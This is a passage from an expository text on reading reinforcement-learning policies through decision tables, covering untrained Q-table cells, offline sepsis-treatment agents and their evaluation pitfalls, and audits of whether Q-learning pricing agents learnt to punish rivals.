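
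The share of decisions in which the agent takes each action does not depend on how the actions are numbered. This share is also an average of a variable that is 1 when the agent takes the action and 0 otherwise, so an investigator can calculate partial dependence or individual curves for each action separately. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) takes this approach for agents with discrete actions, explaining how the features of a state affect the probability of each action.

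Unordered actions also need a different measure of spread, such as the chance that two steps drawn at random from the cell have different actions. This is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each action. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 0.5 for the prescriptions above.

### Memory, missing variables and exploration

A cell can also be mixed because the table leaves out something the agent uses, or because some of its actions were random. The five invented heaters below all have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 in the original three bands. All run at full power below 18 degrees and are off above 20, and they differ only in between. (The figures assume evenly spread temperatures, equal time spent warming and cooling, and equal numbers of day and night steps at each temperature.)

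| Rule between 18 and 20 degrees | Standard deviation at 18–20 | Mean at 18–19 | Mean at 19–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on below 19, off above | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| power falls steadily | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| keeps doing what it did last | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on at night, off by day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on or off at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Narrower bands separate the first two heaters from the others but cannot separate the last three from one another, because the temperature alone doesn't determine what those do. The investigator has to split the cell by something else. The previous action accounts for all the spread in the third heater. It also accounts for most of the spread in the fourth if the temperature stays in the band for many steps at a time, since most night steps then follow other night steps. To tell the third heater's rule from the fourth's, the investigator can look in the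 log for steps where day turns to night, or night to day, within the band. The rules also differ when the temperature rises past 18 degrees by day, where only the third heater stays on, and when it falls past 20 at night, where only the fourth turns on.

The spread in a cell has two parts:

variance in the cell = average variance within each state + variance between the states' mean actions

The whole variance of 0.25 is within states for the random heater and between states for the heater that switches at 19 degrees. A deterministic policy has no variance within a state if the state includes everything the policy uses. If its actions vary when every recorded variable is identical, the record is missing an input.

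That input may be the agent's own memory. Recurrent neural networks carry information from one step to the next, so their actions can depend on earlier observations. *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (2015) shows that any such network can be rewritten as a policy without recurrence by adding its memory to the state. A decision table can then include memory as a variable, although a memory of many continuous numbers is hard to divide into useful bands.

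*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) reduces a network's memory to a small number of distinct states, each with its own action. In one test, the resulting machine had ten memory states and treated every observation alike, so its actions depended only on memory. In another, the current observation alone determined the action. A table sorted by observation would describe the second agent perfectly but wouldn't show what determines the first agent's actions. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) reports that an agent for the Atari game Bowling played a fixed sequence of actions and ignored the screen. A table sorted by the ball's position could still show a clear pattern, because the position and the agent's actions both change with time.

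Exploratory moves can also distort a table's averages. Suppose the heater that switches at 19 degrees picks on or off at random in 20 per cent of steps. If all temperatures still occur equally often, its means change from 1, 0.5 and 0 to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so it appears to respond less strongly to temperature. Roll-outs of the frozen policy avoid this. If there is only a training log and it marks the exploratory steps, the investigator should leave them out.

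However, removing the randomness can make an agent perform much worse. Some of the walking agents that He and colleagues trained had an average return of 13,829 when they drew their commands at random from the learnt distributions, but only 899 when they used the centre of each distribution. A table made from the second set of runs would describe a walker that mostly fails. In a task where a simulated dog had to stand, similarly trained agents scored about the same either way.

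*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that randomness can also be part of the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit any predictable player. The table for an agent that randomizes should give the probability of each action in each state, or estimate it from repeated runs, because recording only one choice per state would make a deliberate mixture look like an irregular rule.

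## What do the cells for rarely visited states show?

Training produces random and memory-driven actions, but it has little effect on some other entries in a policy, because the agent seldom or never reached the states they belong to. A frozen policy still gives an action in those states, and a printed table shows it the same way as an action the agent tested thousands of times.

### Initial values and ties

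The designer sets the starting values in a Q-table, often to zero, and each entry keeps its starting value until the agent takes that action in that state. The rows below are for an invented warehouse robot that can move in four directions.

| State | Visits in training | North | East | South | West | Printed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | east |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | north |
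| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | north |

In state B the robot went south once and received −1, which moved the entry for south to −0.3 at a step size of 0.3. The other three entries tie at zero, as do all four in state C. Common software returns the first of the tied entries, and north is the first column, so both cells show "north". If the designer had listed the directions in reverse, both would show "west", while state A would still show "east".

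The entry "north" for state C is accurate, since the frozen robot would go north from there, but nothing in training favoured that choice. A grid average can consist mostly of such entries. If a band has 4 states like A and 16 like C, the table will show the robot going north in 80 per cent of them. A visited average leaves out states that the roll-outs never reach, though a roll-out that starts from an unusual position can include them.

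Starting values also affect cells with a few visits. If every move earns a reward of −1 and there are no other rewards, the entry for each action the robot tries falls below zero, so the largest entry belongs to an untried action until the robot has tried all four. If rewards are positive instead, the first action to earn one has the largest entry. At a step size of 0.3, the starting value's weight in an entry is 70 per cent after one update, 17 per cent after five and 3 per cent after ten.

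Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) state in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that, for Q-learning to reach the correct values, the agent must visit every combination of state and action infinitely often. Real training stops far short of that and concentrates on the states that the agent's own choices lead to. The agent's decisions in rarely visited states, such as a pricing agent's replies to prices it rarely meets, therefore need to be checked separately.

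### Learning from fixed records

An agent that explores can correct some of its mistakes. If it overrates an action, it takes that action, gets a lower reward than it estimated and lowers the estimate. Researchers can't let an untested agent experiment on patients, so they usually train medical agents on records of what doctors did, which is called offline or batch reinforcement learning. If the doctors never took an action in a given state, the agent has no outcome from which to learn that action's value there.

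Suppose 100 patients reach the same severe state, all of them receive heavy treatment, and 55 die. If survival counts +1 and death −1, the average outcome of heavy treatment is (45 − 55) / 100 = −0.10. Nobody went untreated, so the entry for "no treatment" still has its starting value. With the same records, the table recommends no treatment if that value is 0 and heavy treatment if it is −1.

A neural network has no such starting entry. It estimates a value for every action in every state by extrapolating from the cases it was trained on, so its estimates for untested actions look the same as the others. Riachi and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto and others which found that agents trained on fixed records overestimate the returns of unseen combinations of states and actions, even when the records come from an optimal decision-maker. The update rule makes this worse because it uses the largest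 of 25 uncertain estimates in the next state's row, which is likely to be too high. The error then spreads to earlier states, and the agent gets no new experience to correct it.

### The sepsis agents of 2017 and 2018

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but there is no general agreement on the doses of fluids and vasopressors. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained an agent to choose these doses. They took 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and divided each stay into four-hour steps with 48 measurements per step. They defined five dose levels for each of the two treatments, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors had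 given, which makes 25 possible actions.

The agent was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. It received +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. Smaller rewards along the way depended on blood lactate and on the SOFA score, which sums ratings of failure in six organ systems and ranges from 0 to 24.

To explain the policy, Raghu and colleagues sorted the test patients' time steps into three bands by SOFA score. For each band they drew two 5 × 5 histograms, one of the doctors' actions and one of the agent's.

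| SOFA score | Doctors | Agent | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 5 | rarely give vasopressors | rarely gives them | the agent has learnt a key feature of medical practice |
| 5 to 15 | rarely give vasopressors | rarely gives them | the same |
| over 15 | give vasopressors more often | differs from the doctors | too few data, so the agent may be unsuitable for decision support |

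Histograms avoid the cancellation that affects averages, but they weight each state by how often it occurred while doctors were treating the patients. The agent's histogram therefore shows what it would recommend in states that the doctors' decisions had produced. If the agent were in charge of treatment, it would meet a different mix of states.

Raghu and colleagues themselves attributed the mismatch in the top band to the small number of very sick patients in the records, and advised against relying on the policy for such patients.

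A year later, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reported policies trained on 19,275 patients from the same database. Two of the 2017 authors, Komorowski and Celi, took part. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. Gottesman and colleagues attributed this to the records, in which most of the sickest patients received aggressive treatment and many of them died, while untreated cases of the same severity were almost absent. The algorithm therefore tended to favour actions that doctors rarely or never took over treatments with known poor outcomes.

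A bigger hospital database would not solve this problem, because twice as many severe patients, all heavily treated, would still provide no information about leaving them untreated. More data would be enough if the only problem were a shortage of severe cases, as in the 2017 explanation.

Riachi and colleagues suggest that the 2017 reward also contributed, because it penalised high SOFA scores and so reduced the returns that followed aggressive treatment. This effect is small under the published formula, which subtracts 0.025 for each step with an unchanged score and 0.125 for each point the score rises, compared with 15 for a death.

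In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues had an agent decide only when to intubate patients, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. The agent had learnt to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could give. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. Someone reading a table of the first agent's decisions could easily have concluded that it preferred ventilators to other treatments.

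They also checked how much the recommendations depend on how states are defined. They grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters with k-means, a method that starts from randomly chosen centres, and learned a policy with one row per cluster. When they repeated this four times with new random starts, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 ± 5 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 ± 2 per cent. If all 25 actions were equally common, two unrelated policies would agree 4 per cent of the time. Most of the recommendations therefore depended on arbitrary details of the clustering.

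### Plots of mortality against the dose gap

Raghu and colleagues also plotted mortality against the difference, at each time step, between the dose the agent recommended and the dose the doctor gave. For SOFA scores of 5 to 15, mortality was low where the two doses matched and rose as the difference grew, which they took as a sign that the policy might be valid. For scores over 15, mortality was not lowest where the doses matched.

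Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy they had trained and got the same U shape. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody. For vasopressors, the curves for the three policies were indistinguishable.

The policy that never treats always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap between the recommended and received doses equals the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap even if the drug does no harm.

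The other curves look similar because of how the dose levels were defined. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the quartiles are extremely uneven. Suppose the typical doses at the five levels are 0, 1, 2, 5 and 40 units. For a patient who received 40, the gap is 40 if the agent recommends nothing and 35 if it recommends the fourth level. Any recommendation below the top level therefore puts this patient at nearly the same point on the plot.

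### How few patients an evaluation may use

Statistical methods for judging a policy from someone else's records also depend on overlap between the two. Importance sampling gives each recorded patient the weight

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the agent's probability of the action the doctor took at step t, b is the doctors' own probability of taking it, and the product runs over the patient's whole stay. If the agent always takes the same action in the same state, one disagreement makes the weight zero. An agent that agrees with doctors on 70 per cent of steps, independently each time, would match all 13 steps of an average stay for only 1 patient in 100.

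In the test set that Gottesman and colleagues used, an average of 25 out of 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even under a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight. One version of the method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the only patients left in the calculation were those who had needed neither drug.

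### Uncertainty and mixed states

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) built a display that separates poor actions from untested ones. Their agent has a table of 200 states and 30 actions, or 6,000 entries, learned from 335,703 recorded steps. There are 56 steps per entry on average, but they are spread very unevenly because of doctors' habits. They drew 100 new samples of patients from the data, with repeats allowed, and relearned the table from each. This procedure, called the bootstrap, shows how much each value depends on which patients happened to be in the records. The display marks each action as accepted, rejected or unobserved. In one state, the agent recommends 500 to 960 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, and the display shows doctors which alternatives are about as good.

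The agent rejected 69.9 per cent of the doctors' recorded actions at a stated confidence of 99 per cent. This figure warrants caution because the test compares two sets of 100 bootstrap values, so drawing more samples would make ever smaller differences count as significant. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the bootstrap cannot detect bias in the original records.

Liu and colleagues identified one such bias, which arises even where counts are high. For example, a state might mix 80 mildly ill patients, all untreated, with 20 severely ill patients, all treated. If four of the untreated patients and eight of the treated patients die, the table shows 5 per cent mortality without treatment and 40 per cent with it. The agent then recommends no treatment for all 100, even if 12 of the severely ill would have died without it. The printed recommendation looks the same as one caused by missing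 data. To reduce the bias, they gave more weight to measurements that correlate with treatment and outcome before forming the clusters. This made the states more uniform, although some mixing remained.

The agent agreed with doctors more about vasopressors than about fluids. Part of the agreement about vasopressors was automatic, because the agent couldn't recommend one in states where no doctor had given one. Restricting an agent to actions doctors took in the same state makes it safer, but it also makes the agent's resemblance to doctors weaker evidence of what it has learnt.

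### Coverage and evaluation since 2025

Recent medical agents often have such restrictions built in. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) keeps a table of states but adds two constraints against combinations that the records rarely or never contain. One, batch-constrained Q-learning, rules out actions that doctors were unlikely to choose.

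Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used the same constraint on 18,377 intensive-care stays. They also reported an effective sample size for each policy, which accounts for unequal weights as well as zero ones:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size (ESS) for 100 patients is 100 if they all have equal weights, and close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. The doctors scored 94.09, and the maximum score of 100 would mean that every patient survived. Policies with a tiny ESS had estimated scores close to 100, and the estimates fell as the ESS rose. Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum ESS before choosing a policy, though they picked the cut-offs by hand.

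For 15 of the 16 policies in Sun and Tang's more stable group, the 95 per cent interval from importance sampling included the doctors' score. The charts of the agents' actions still differed substantially from the doctors', and Sun and Tang list this difference as a limit on clinical usefulness. Constraints of this kind don't by themselves produce a policy that resembles ordinary practice.

Other work shows that the usable share of the records can still be small. *Smart Imitator* reports the ESS beside the estimated value of each sepsis policy. The ESS is 37,915 for the doctors' own policy and between 80 and 1,266 for the seven learned policies. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) points out that investigators must first estimate how likely doctors were to take each action, and that this estimate is worst for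 rare actions, which also get the largest weights. The paper evaluates its agent in a learned model of patients instead.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also limits the choice, using a language model trained on doctors' decisions to propose eight actions. A separate network then picks the one with the highest estimated value, favouring actions on which its two estimates agree. The system is much larger than a simple agent, but its 25 actions are the familiar combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels.

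Pei and colleagues also let the value network choose freely among all 25 actions. In the evaluation, 91.8 per cent of the step-by-step ratios then hit a preset limit, a factor of 20 in either direction, compared with 47 to 48 per cent with the eight proposals. The restricted policy scored 0.881 against 0.667 for doctors, on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the same method gave a random policy −1.498, which is below the lowest possible score, and Pei and colleagues report a low ESS for every policy that departed from the doctors'. At a second hospital, the interval for the difference from doctors included zero.

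Their treatment map is a decision table that also prints the number of states in each cell. Its 25 cells, arranged by blood pressure and lactate, show the probability of starting each drug. The map covers 1,500 states, three from each of 500 test patients, for an average of 60 per cell. The counts show how many decisions were averaged in each cell, but not how many training patients received the drug in similar circumstances, which matters more for the value estimates.

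Pei and colleagues break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered action, and action 0 means giving neither drug. Exact ties between a network's estimates should be rare, so the rule probably has little effect on a network's policy. In a Q-table that starts at zero, the same rule would withhold both drugs in every unvisited state.

Researchers can also test a policy on simulated patients. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulators from the MIMIC-III records and ran sepsis policies in them. Simulated patients can reach states that doctors' patients seldom reached, but the simulators also have few records of those states, so their predictions may be wrong in the same places as the agent's.

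*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* still uses an older approach. It compares histograms of the doctors' and the agent's actions over 255,748 fifteen-minute periods of surgery and finds them similar. Rare emergencies make up so few of these periods that the agent could act completely differently from the doctors in them and the histograms would still look similar.

Estimates of lives saved also still come only from records of patients whom the agents didn't treat. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, report that their best policy for the blood thinner heparin would cut mortality from 1.83 to 0.74 per cent. One agent they compare, a Q-learning agent, has only the total SOFA score as its state, so a patient with failing kidneys and one with failing lungs are in the same state if their totals match. *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study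 of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock, which projected that a learned rule for starting vasopressin would reduce the odds of death by 19 per cent.

### Counts, blanks and error bars

The simplest remedy is to print the number of recorded steps in each cell. If the agent was trained on fixed records, the table also needs the number of times the decision-makers took the action that the agent recommends, which can be zero even in a cell with thousands of steps. In the example of the 100 severely ill patients, the cell would read "no treatment, 0 of 100".

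Visit counts are reliable only if the records are complete and accurate. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) found that about 72 per cent of patients in a sepsis data set had incomplete treatment histories for the 48-hour window, mostly because they left intensive care early. Cells for later hours therefore over-represent patients who were slow to recover. Recorded treatments can also differ from the treatments patients received. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used a method that allows for such hidden actions to re-evaluate three simple rules for giving fluids, and concluded that allowing for them may change how the rules compare.

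Cells with too few cases should be blank or visibly marked. There is no natural cut-off, but the precision of a simple average gives some guidance. If half the patients in a cell survive, the 95 per cent interval for the survival rate extends about 20 percentage points either side with 25 patients, and 10 points with 100. Blanking suits a table meant to show what the agent has learnt. If the table is meant to show what the agent would do after deployment, the action should stay, with a mark, because the frozen policy will carry it out.

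To show uncertainty, an investigator can retrain the agent on resampled data, with new random starts and different initial values, and print the share of runs in which it chooses the same action. Reordering the actions takes little effort and reveals ties. For the warehouse robot, "east" in state A would stay the same in all of these checks. The cells for B and C would change with the order of the columns, so the table should mark them as untrained.

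## Did pricing agents learn to punish their rivals?

After training, two of the pricing agents that Calvano and colleagues studied usually repeat the same one or two pairs of prices, and most of their 225 states no longer occur. The best-known claim about these agents is that they learnt to punish each other for undercutting. Calvano and colleagues based this claim on what the agents do in the other states. When one agent cuts its price, the other responds with low prices for a few periods. Other economists have since tested the claim in several ways.

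### The forced price cut

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, an agent for each firm chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The benchmark for competition is the Nash price, about 1.47. If both firms charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing only its own price. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93. Each agent's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, its reward is its firm's profit, and its discount factor is 0.95. The trained agents mostly settled on prices between the two benchmarks, and on average they made 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms.

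To find out why neither agent undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues ran what economists call an impulse-response test. They froze both policies, let prices settle and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period if its rival's price stayed the same. Both agents then followed their own tables again. On average, the rival lowered its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In one example, the rival dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small, and the cut lowered the first agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent. Across all runs, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

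A table of average actions would have hidden this pattern. When Calvano and colleagues averaged the policies across training runs, the prices were fairly competitive and almost the same throughout the table. When they averaged only the runs that had settled on the same pair of prices, the table had a spike at that pair and no recognisable pattern elsewhere.

They follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using the word "collusion" only for high prices that a system of rewards and punishments supports. This excludes high prices that result from poor learning, which they argue matter less to competition authorities because firms would soon replace software that fails to optimise.

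### What a punishment scheme requires

The logic is easier to follow with two prices than with 15. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel reduce the market to the Nash price ("low") and the monopoly price ("high"), which gives these profits per period:

| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.3375 |
| low | high | 0.3679 |
| low | low | 0.2229 |
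| high | low | 0.1180 |

If the rival always charges the high price, a firm should undercut it forever and earn 0.3679 each period instead of 0.3375. If the rival instead uses a grim trigger, it charges the high price until somebody charges the low one, then charges the low price forever. Staying at the high price is then worth 0.3375 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.75 in discounted profit, while undercutting is worth 0.3679 + 0.95 × 0.2229 / (1 − 0.95) = 4.60, so a firm that knows the rival's rule will not undercut.

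In the theory of repeated games, a punishment scheme consists of a path of prices and a response to departures that makes them unprofitable. Economists often also require the threat to be credible, meaning that carrying out the punishment is the best choice once a departure has happened. A scheme may respond to price rises as well as cuts, since both leave the path. It must deter every kind of departure, including plans that last for many periods, so showing that one particular cut loses money is not enough to establish that a scheme exists.

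### Price rises, two-price tables and new partners

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars, and that agents can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and penalise departures from them. They accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, so their finding doesn't rule out a punishment scheme. But it makes the usual interpretation of the price war less convincing, because a firm that wants high prices has no obvious reason to retaliate when its rival raises its price.

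A more basic objection, from den Boer and colleagues, is that the pattern after a forced cut can arise without a punishment scheme. Their example uses the two-price market and the following pair of rules:

| Last prices (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 1's next price | Firm 2's next price |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | high |
| high, low | high | high |
| low, high | low | low |
| low, low | high | high |

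When both prices are high and firm 1 is forced to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the one after. Firm 1 gains 0.0304 in the period of the cut and loses 0.1146 in the next, so the cut is unprofitable at a discount factor of 0.95. This is a small-scale version of the published pattern. But if firm 2 charged the low price in every period, firm 1 would keep charging the high price, and firm 2 would earn 9 per cent more than it does by cooperating. The high prices last only because firm 2's table doesn't contain this strategy.

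Den Boer and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of this small market to check how often training produced punishing rules. In 41 per cent, both agents learnt "win-stay, lose-shift", a rule that charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. Another 2.4 per cent ended with two grim triggers. Both pairs of rules are equilibria in which undercutting brings punishment. Many of these simple Q-learning agents therefore did learn to punish, but both agents charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so a substantial share of the high prices had some other explanation.

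A third criticism concerns how agents behave with new opponents. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) describe an experiment in which Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained agents in separate runs on a grid of 20 prices, froze them and paired them with each other. On average, prices fell back to the Nash level. Eschenbaum and his co-authors attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each agent had learnt to suit only its own training partner. Agents whose state was only their own last price kept prices high with new partners too.

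### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso brought these tests together and added several of their own. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the original 15-price market, for two million steps each, and ran every test on the same frozen tables. To measure prices, they use a collusion index:

CI = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

The index (CI) is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. The average pair scored 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

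They first repeated the forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. This answers another objection from den Boer and colleagues, that Calvano and colleagues' averages could conceal many runs with a different pattern.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead forced one agent's price up to the monopoly level, the rival's price still fell in 960 pairs. On average it dropped from 1.78 to about 1.51 and then recovered. The direction of the shock made little difference, as Epivent and Lambin had found.

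Prices may fall after almost any disturbance because the agents' table cells for unusual states contain good replies to a rival that chooses at random. Exploration updates those cells mostly early in training, when both agents still choose largely at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a random rival is 1.58. On this explanation, an agent that has settled at 1.78 would drop to about 1.58 whenever something moved it out of its usual state. In Calvano and colleagues' results, the rival's next price was roughly 1.5 to 1.6 whether it had been charging 1.66 or 1.93, and the depth of the cut had little effect. A fixed punishment price would produce much the same figures, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

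The next test used a scripted opponent that followed a grim trigger, charging the cooperative price until its rival defected and the Nash price forever after. Play began at the cooperative price because, from a random starting state, the opponent would have treated the first prices as a defection and punished from the start. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 trained agents (77 per cent) had undercut the opponent and set off the permanent punishment. Against nine scripted opponents, some punishing and some not, the agents' average index was 0.155.

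This is good evidence that most of the agents don't recognise a threat from an unfamiliar opponent, but weaker evidence about whether they punish, since an agent could retaliate against undercutting and still undercut others. The frozen agents also couldn't learn what the opponent would do. They saw only the last two prices, and for an agent that had settled on other prices, the starting state may have been one it had rarely visited.

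Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then looked at a slice of each agent's table, holding the agent's own last price at the level it had settled on and varying the rival's last price. They compared the agent's replies with the best reply for a single period, which rises steadily with the rival's price. The average rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Individual agents ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.

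A low correlation is compatible with strict punishment, so the average is limited evidence of whether the agents punished their rivals. For example, an agent might charge the high price after its rival charges 1.78, the tenth price on the grid, and the Nash price after anything else. It would punish every departure from 1.78, but its replies would have a rank correlation of only 0.12 with a steadily rising curve. If it also charged the high price after prices above 1.78, the correlation would be 0.85. The wide range of correlations is more informative because it shows that the agents did not respond to their rivals in a common way. Their full tables looked random except around the prices they had settled on.

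Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand to check that a table of this size can contain one. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and otherwise cooperates. The second does the same, but also charges the Nash price whenever its own last price was the Nash price, so it never stops once it starts. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, the first punished for five periods and then cooperated again, while the second kept punishing. Both rules appear as clean bands on the printed grid. Both also fit in a table the same size as the learnt ones, so the irregularity of the learnt tables comes from training.

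### Why prices return after any shock

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the recovery of prices after a cut to the interaction of two frozen lookup tables, although it looks like forgiveness. A state is the pair of prices the two agents last set, and the tables use it to determine the next pair, so each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state. Because the number of states is finite, every sequence of prices eventually settles into a single state or a repeating cycle. That state or cycle is an attractor, and the states that lead to it are its basin.

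In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89.3 per cent), all 225 states led to the same attractor, so prices return to it after a cut or any other disturbance. To see how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of Q-tables with random numbers and repeated the test, with five trials per pair.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
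| States in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials in which prices returned | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average steps to return | 5.14 | 14.08 |
| Returns to an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Prices returned in 70 per cent of trials with untrained tables, so a return is poor evidence of a strategy. Training made the return faster and more reliable, and the resulting prices were more often high.

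Calvano and colleagues had already reported a similar result for their own agents. In 92 per cent of their runs, prices reached the long-run level from every possible state, which they took as a sign that the agents restart cooperation even after both have departed from it. They also argued against a mechanical explanation, because after a small forced cut both agents charged even less than the forced price before recovering. They thought this would be hard to explain in a stable system that simply drifts back to rest. The argument works for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which passes through nearby positions on its way, but neighbouring cells in a lookup table can contain any prices, so the route back to the attractor can include very low ones.

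A single attractor doesn't rule out punishment either. If both firms in the two-price market follow win-stay, lose-shift, every state leads back to high prices, the only attractor. After one firm cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. This pair of rules is also a genuine punishment scheme at a discount factor of 0.95. The attractor result shows that prices would recover with or without punishment, so the evidence for punishment has to come from how much profit a firm loses by undercutting.

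### What undercutting costs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a forced one-period price cut usually loses money, as it did in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92 per cent). On average, the agent gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

They then used dynamic programming, which finds the most profitable action in every state, to calculate each agent's best response to its partner's frozen table. The partner still reacts to each price according to that table. The best response earned 17.5 per cent more discounted profit on average than the agent's own policy, and up to 93.7 per cent more. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

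The two results fit together because the forced-cut test controls the agent for only one period. Afterwards the agent goes back to its own table, which may contain poor replies to the new situation. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) provides an extreme case, in which agents chose among five prices and saw only their own last price. When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, its rival couldn't detect the cut and kept its own price unchanged. The agent that had cut then lowered its price even further before returning to normal. Its profit rose for one period and fell below the usual level for the next few, as if the rival had retaliated. Courthoud calls this self-punishment. The whole loss came from the agent's own table, so an unprofitable cut doesn't prove that the rival responded.

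Exact calculation is a demanding standard because Q-learning agents don't work out their best plan that way. But Courthoud found that ordinary learning can also uncover profitable deviations. When he restarted exploration for one agent and kept its partner's policy fixed, the retrained agent earned more than before. This happened both with agents that received only their own price and with agents that received both prices. When the partner always charged the Nash price, the retrained agent found nothing better.

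These results seem to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' checks, which compared each agent's learnt policy with the best response to its rival's frozen policy. In about half of the runs, both agents were playing a best response in the states that occurred. The average shortfall was 0.2 per cent in those states and 1.8 per cent across all states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read this check as a test of changing one action at a time and then returning to the learnt policy, whereas their own figure is for plans that change many actions in a row. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights on all future steps add up to 20, so a plan that gains about 0.9 per cent of total profit at each step gains about 18 per cent overall. On that reading, both sets of figures can be correct. However, Calvano and colleagues also concluded that no opponent, however clever, could exploit the agents much, and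 the larger figure contradicts this.

Differences in training may explain some of the gap. Calvano and colleagues trained until the policies stopped changing, whereas the audit used a fixed number of steps and regularly restarted the market from random prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs using the original stopping rule. The one-period cut was again unprofitable in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but better training evidently reduces it but does not eliminate it.

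Whether the agents "punish" depends partly on the standard. In most pairs, their policies make a one-period price cut unprofitable, which is arguably a limited form of deterrence. They rarely meet the standard from repeated-game theory, under which a firm that knew its rival's rule would have no reason to undercut. The claim that the agents lower their prices *in order to* deter a rival needs still more support, because even a response that deters a cut may be left over from early training.

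### A convention between two partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen agents from different runs, in 2,000 random matches. The collusion index fell by 80 per cent, from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with new ones. Agents from pairs that had settled on the same price did just as badly, with an index of 0.138, which suggests that differences in price did not cause the fall.

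High prices therefore depend on whether two particular agents' tables are compatible. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe collusion as a convention that a pair of agents keeps, rather than a strategy that one agent has. This is fair, but it doesn't specify what the convention consists of. Two agents that each punish undercutting could still fail to keep prices high when newly paired, if one resumes cooperating only after a price that the other never charges.

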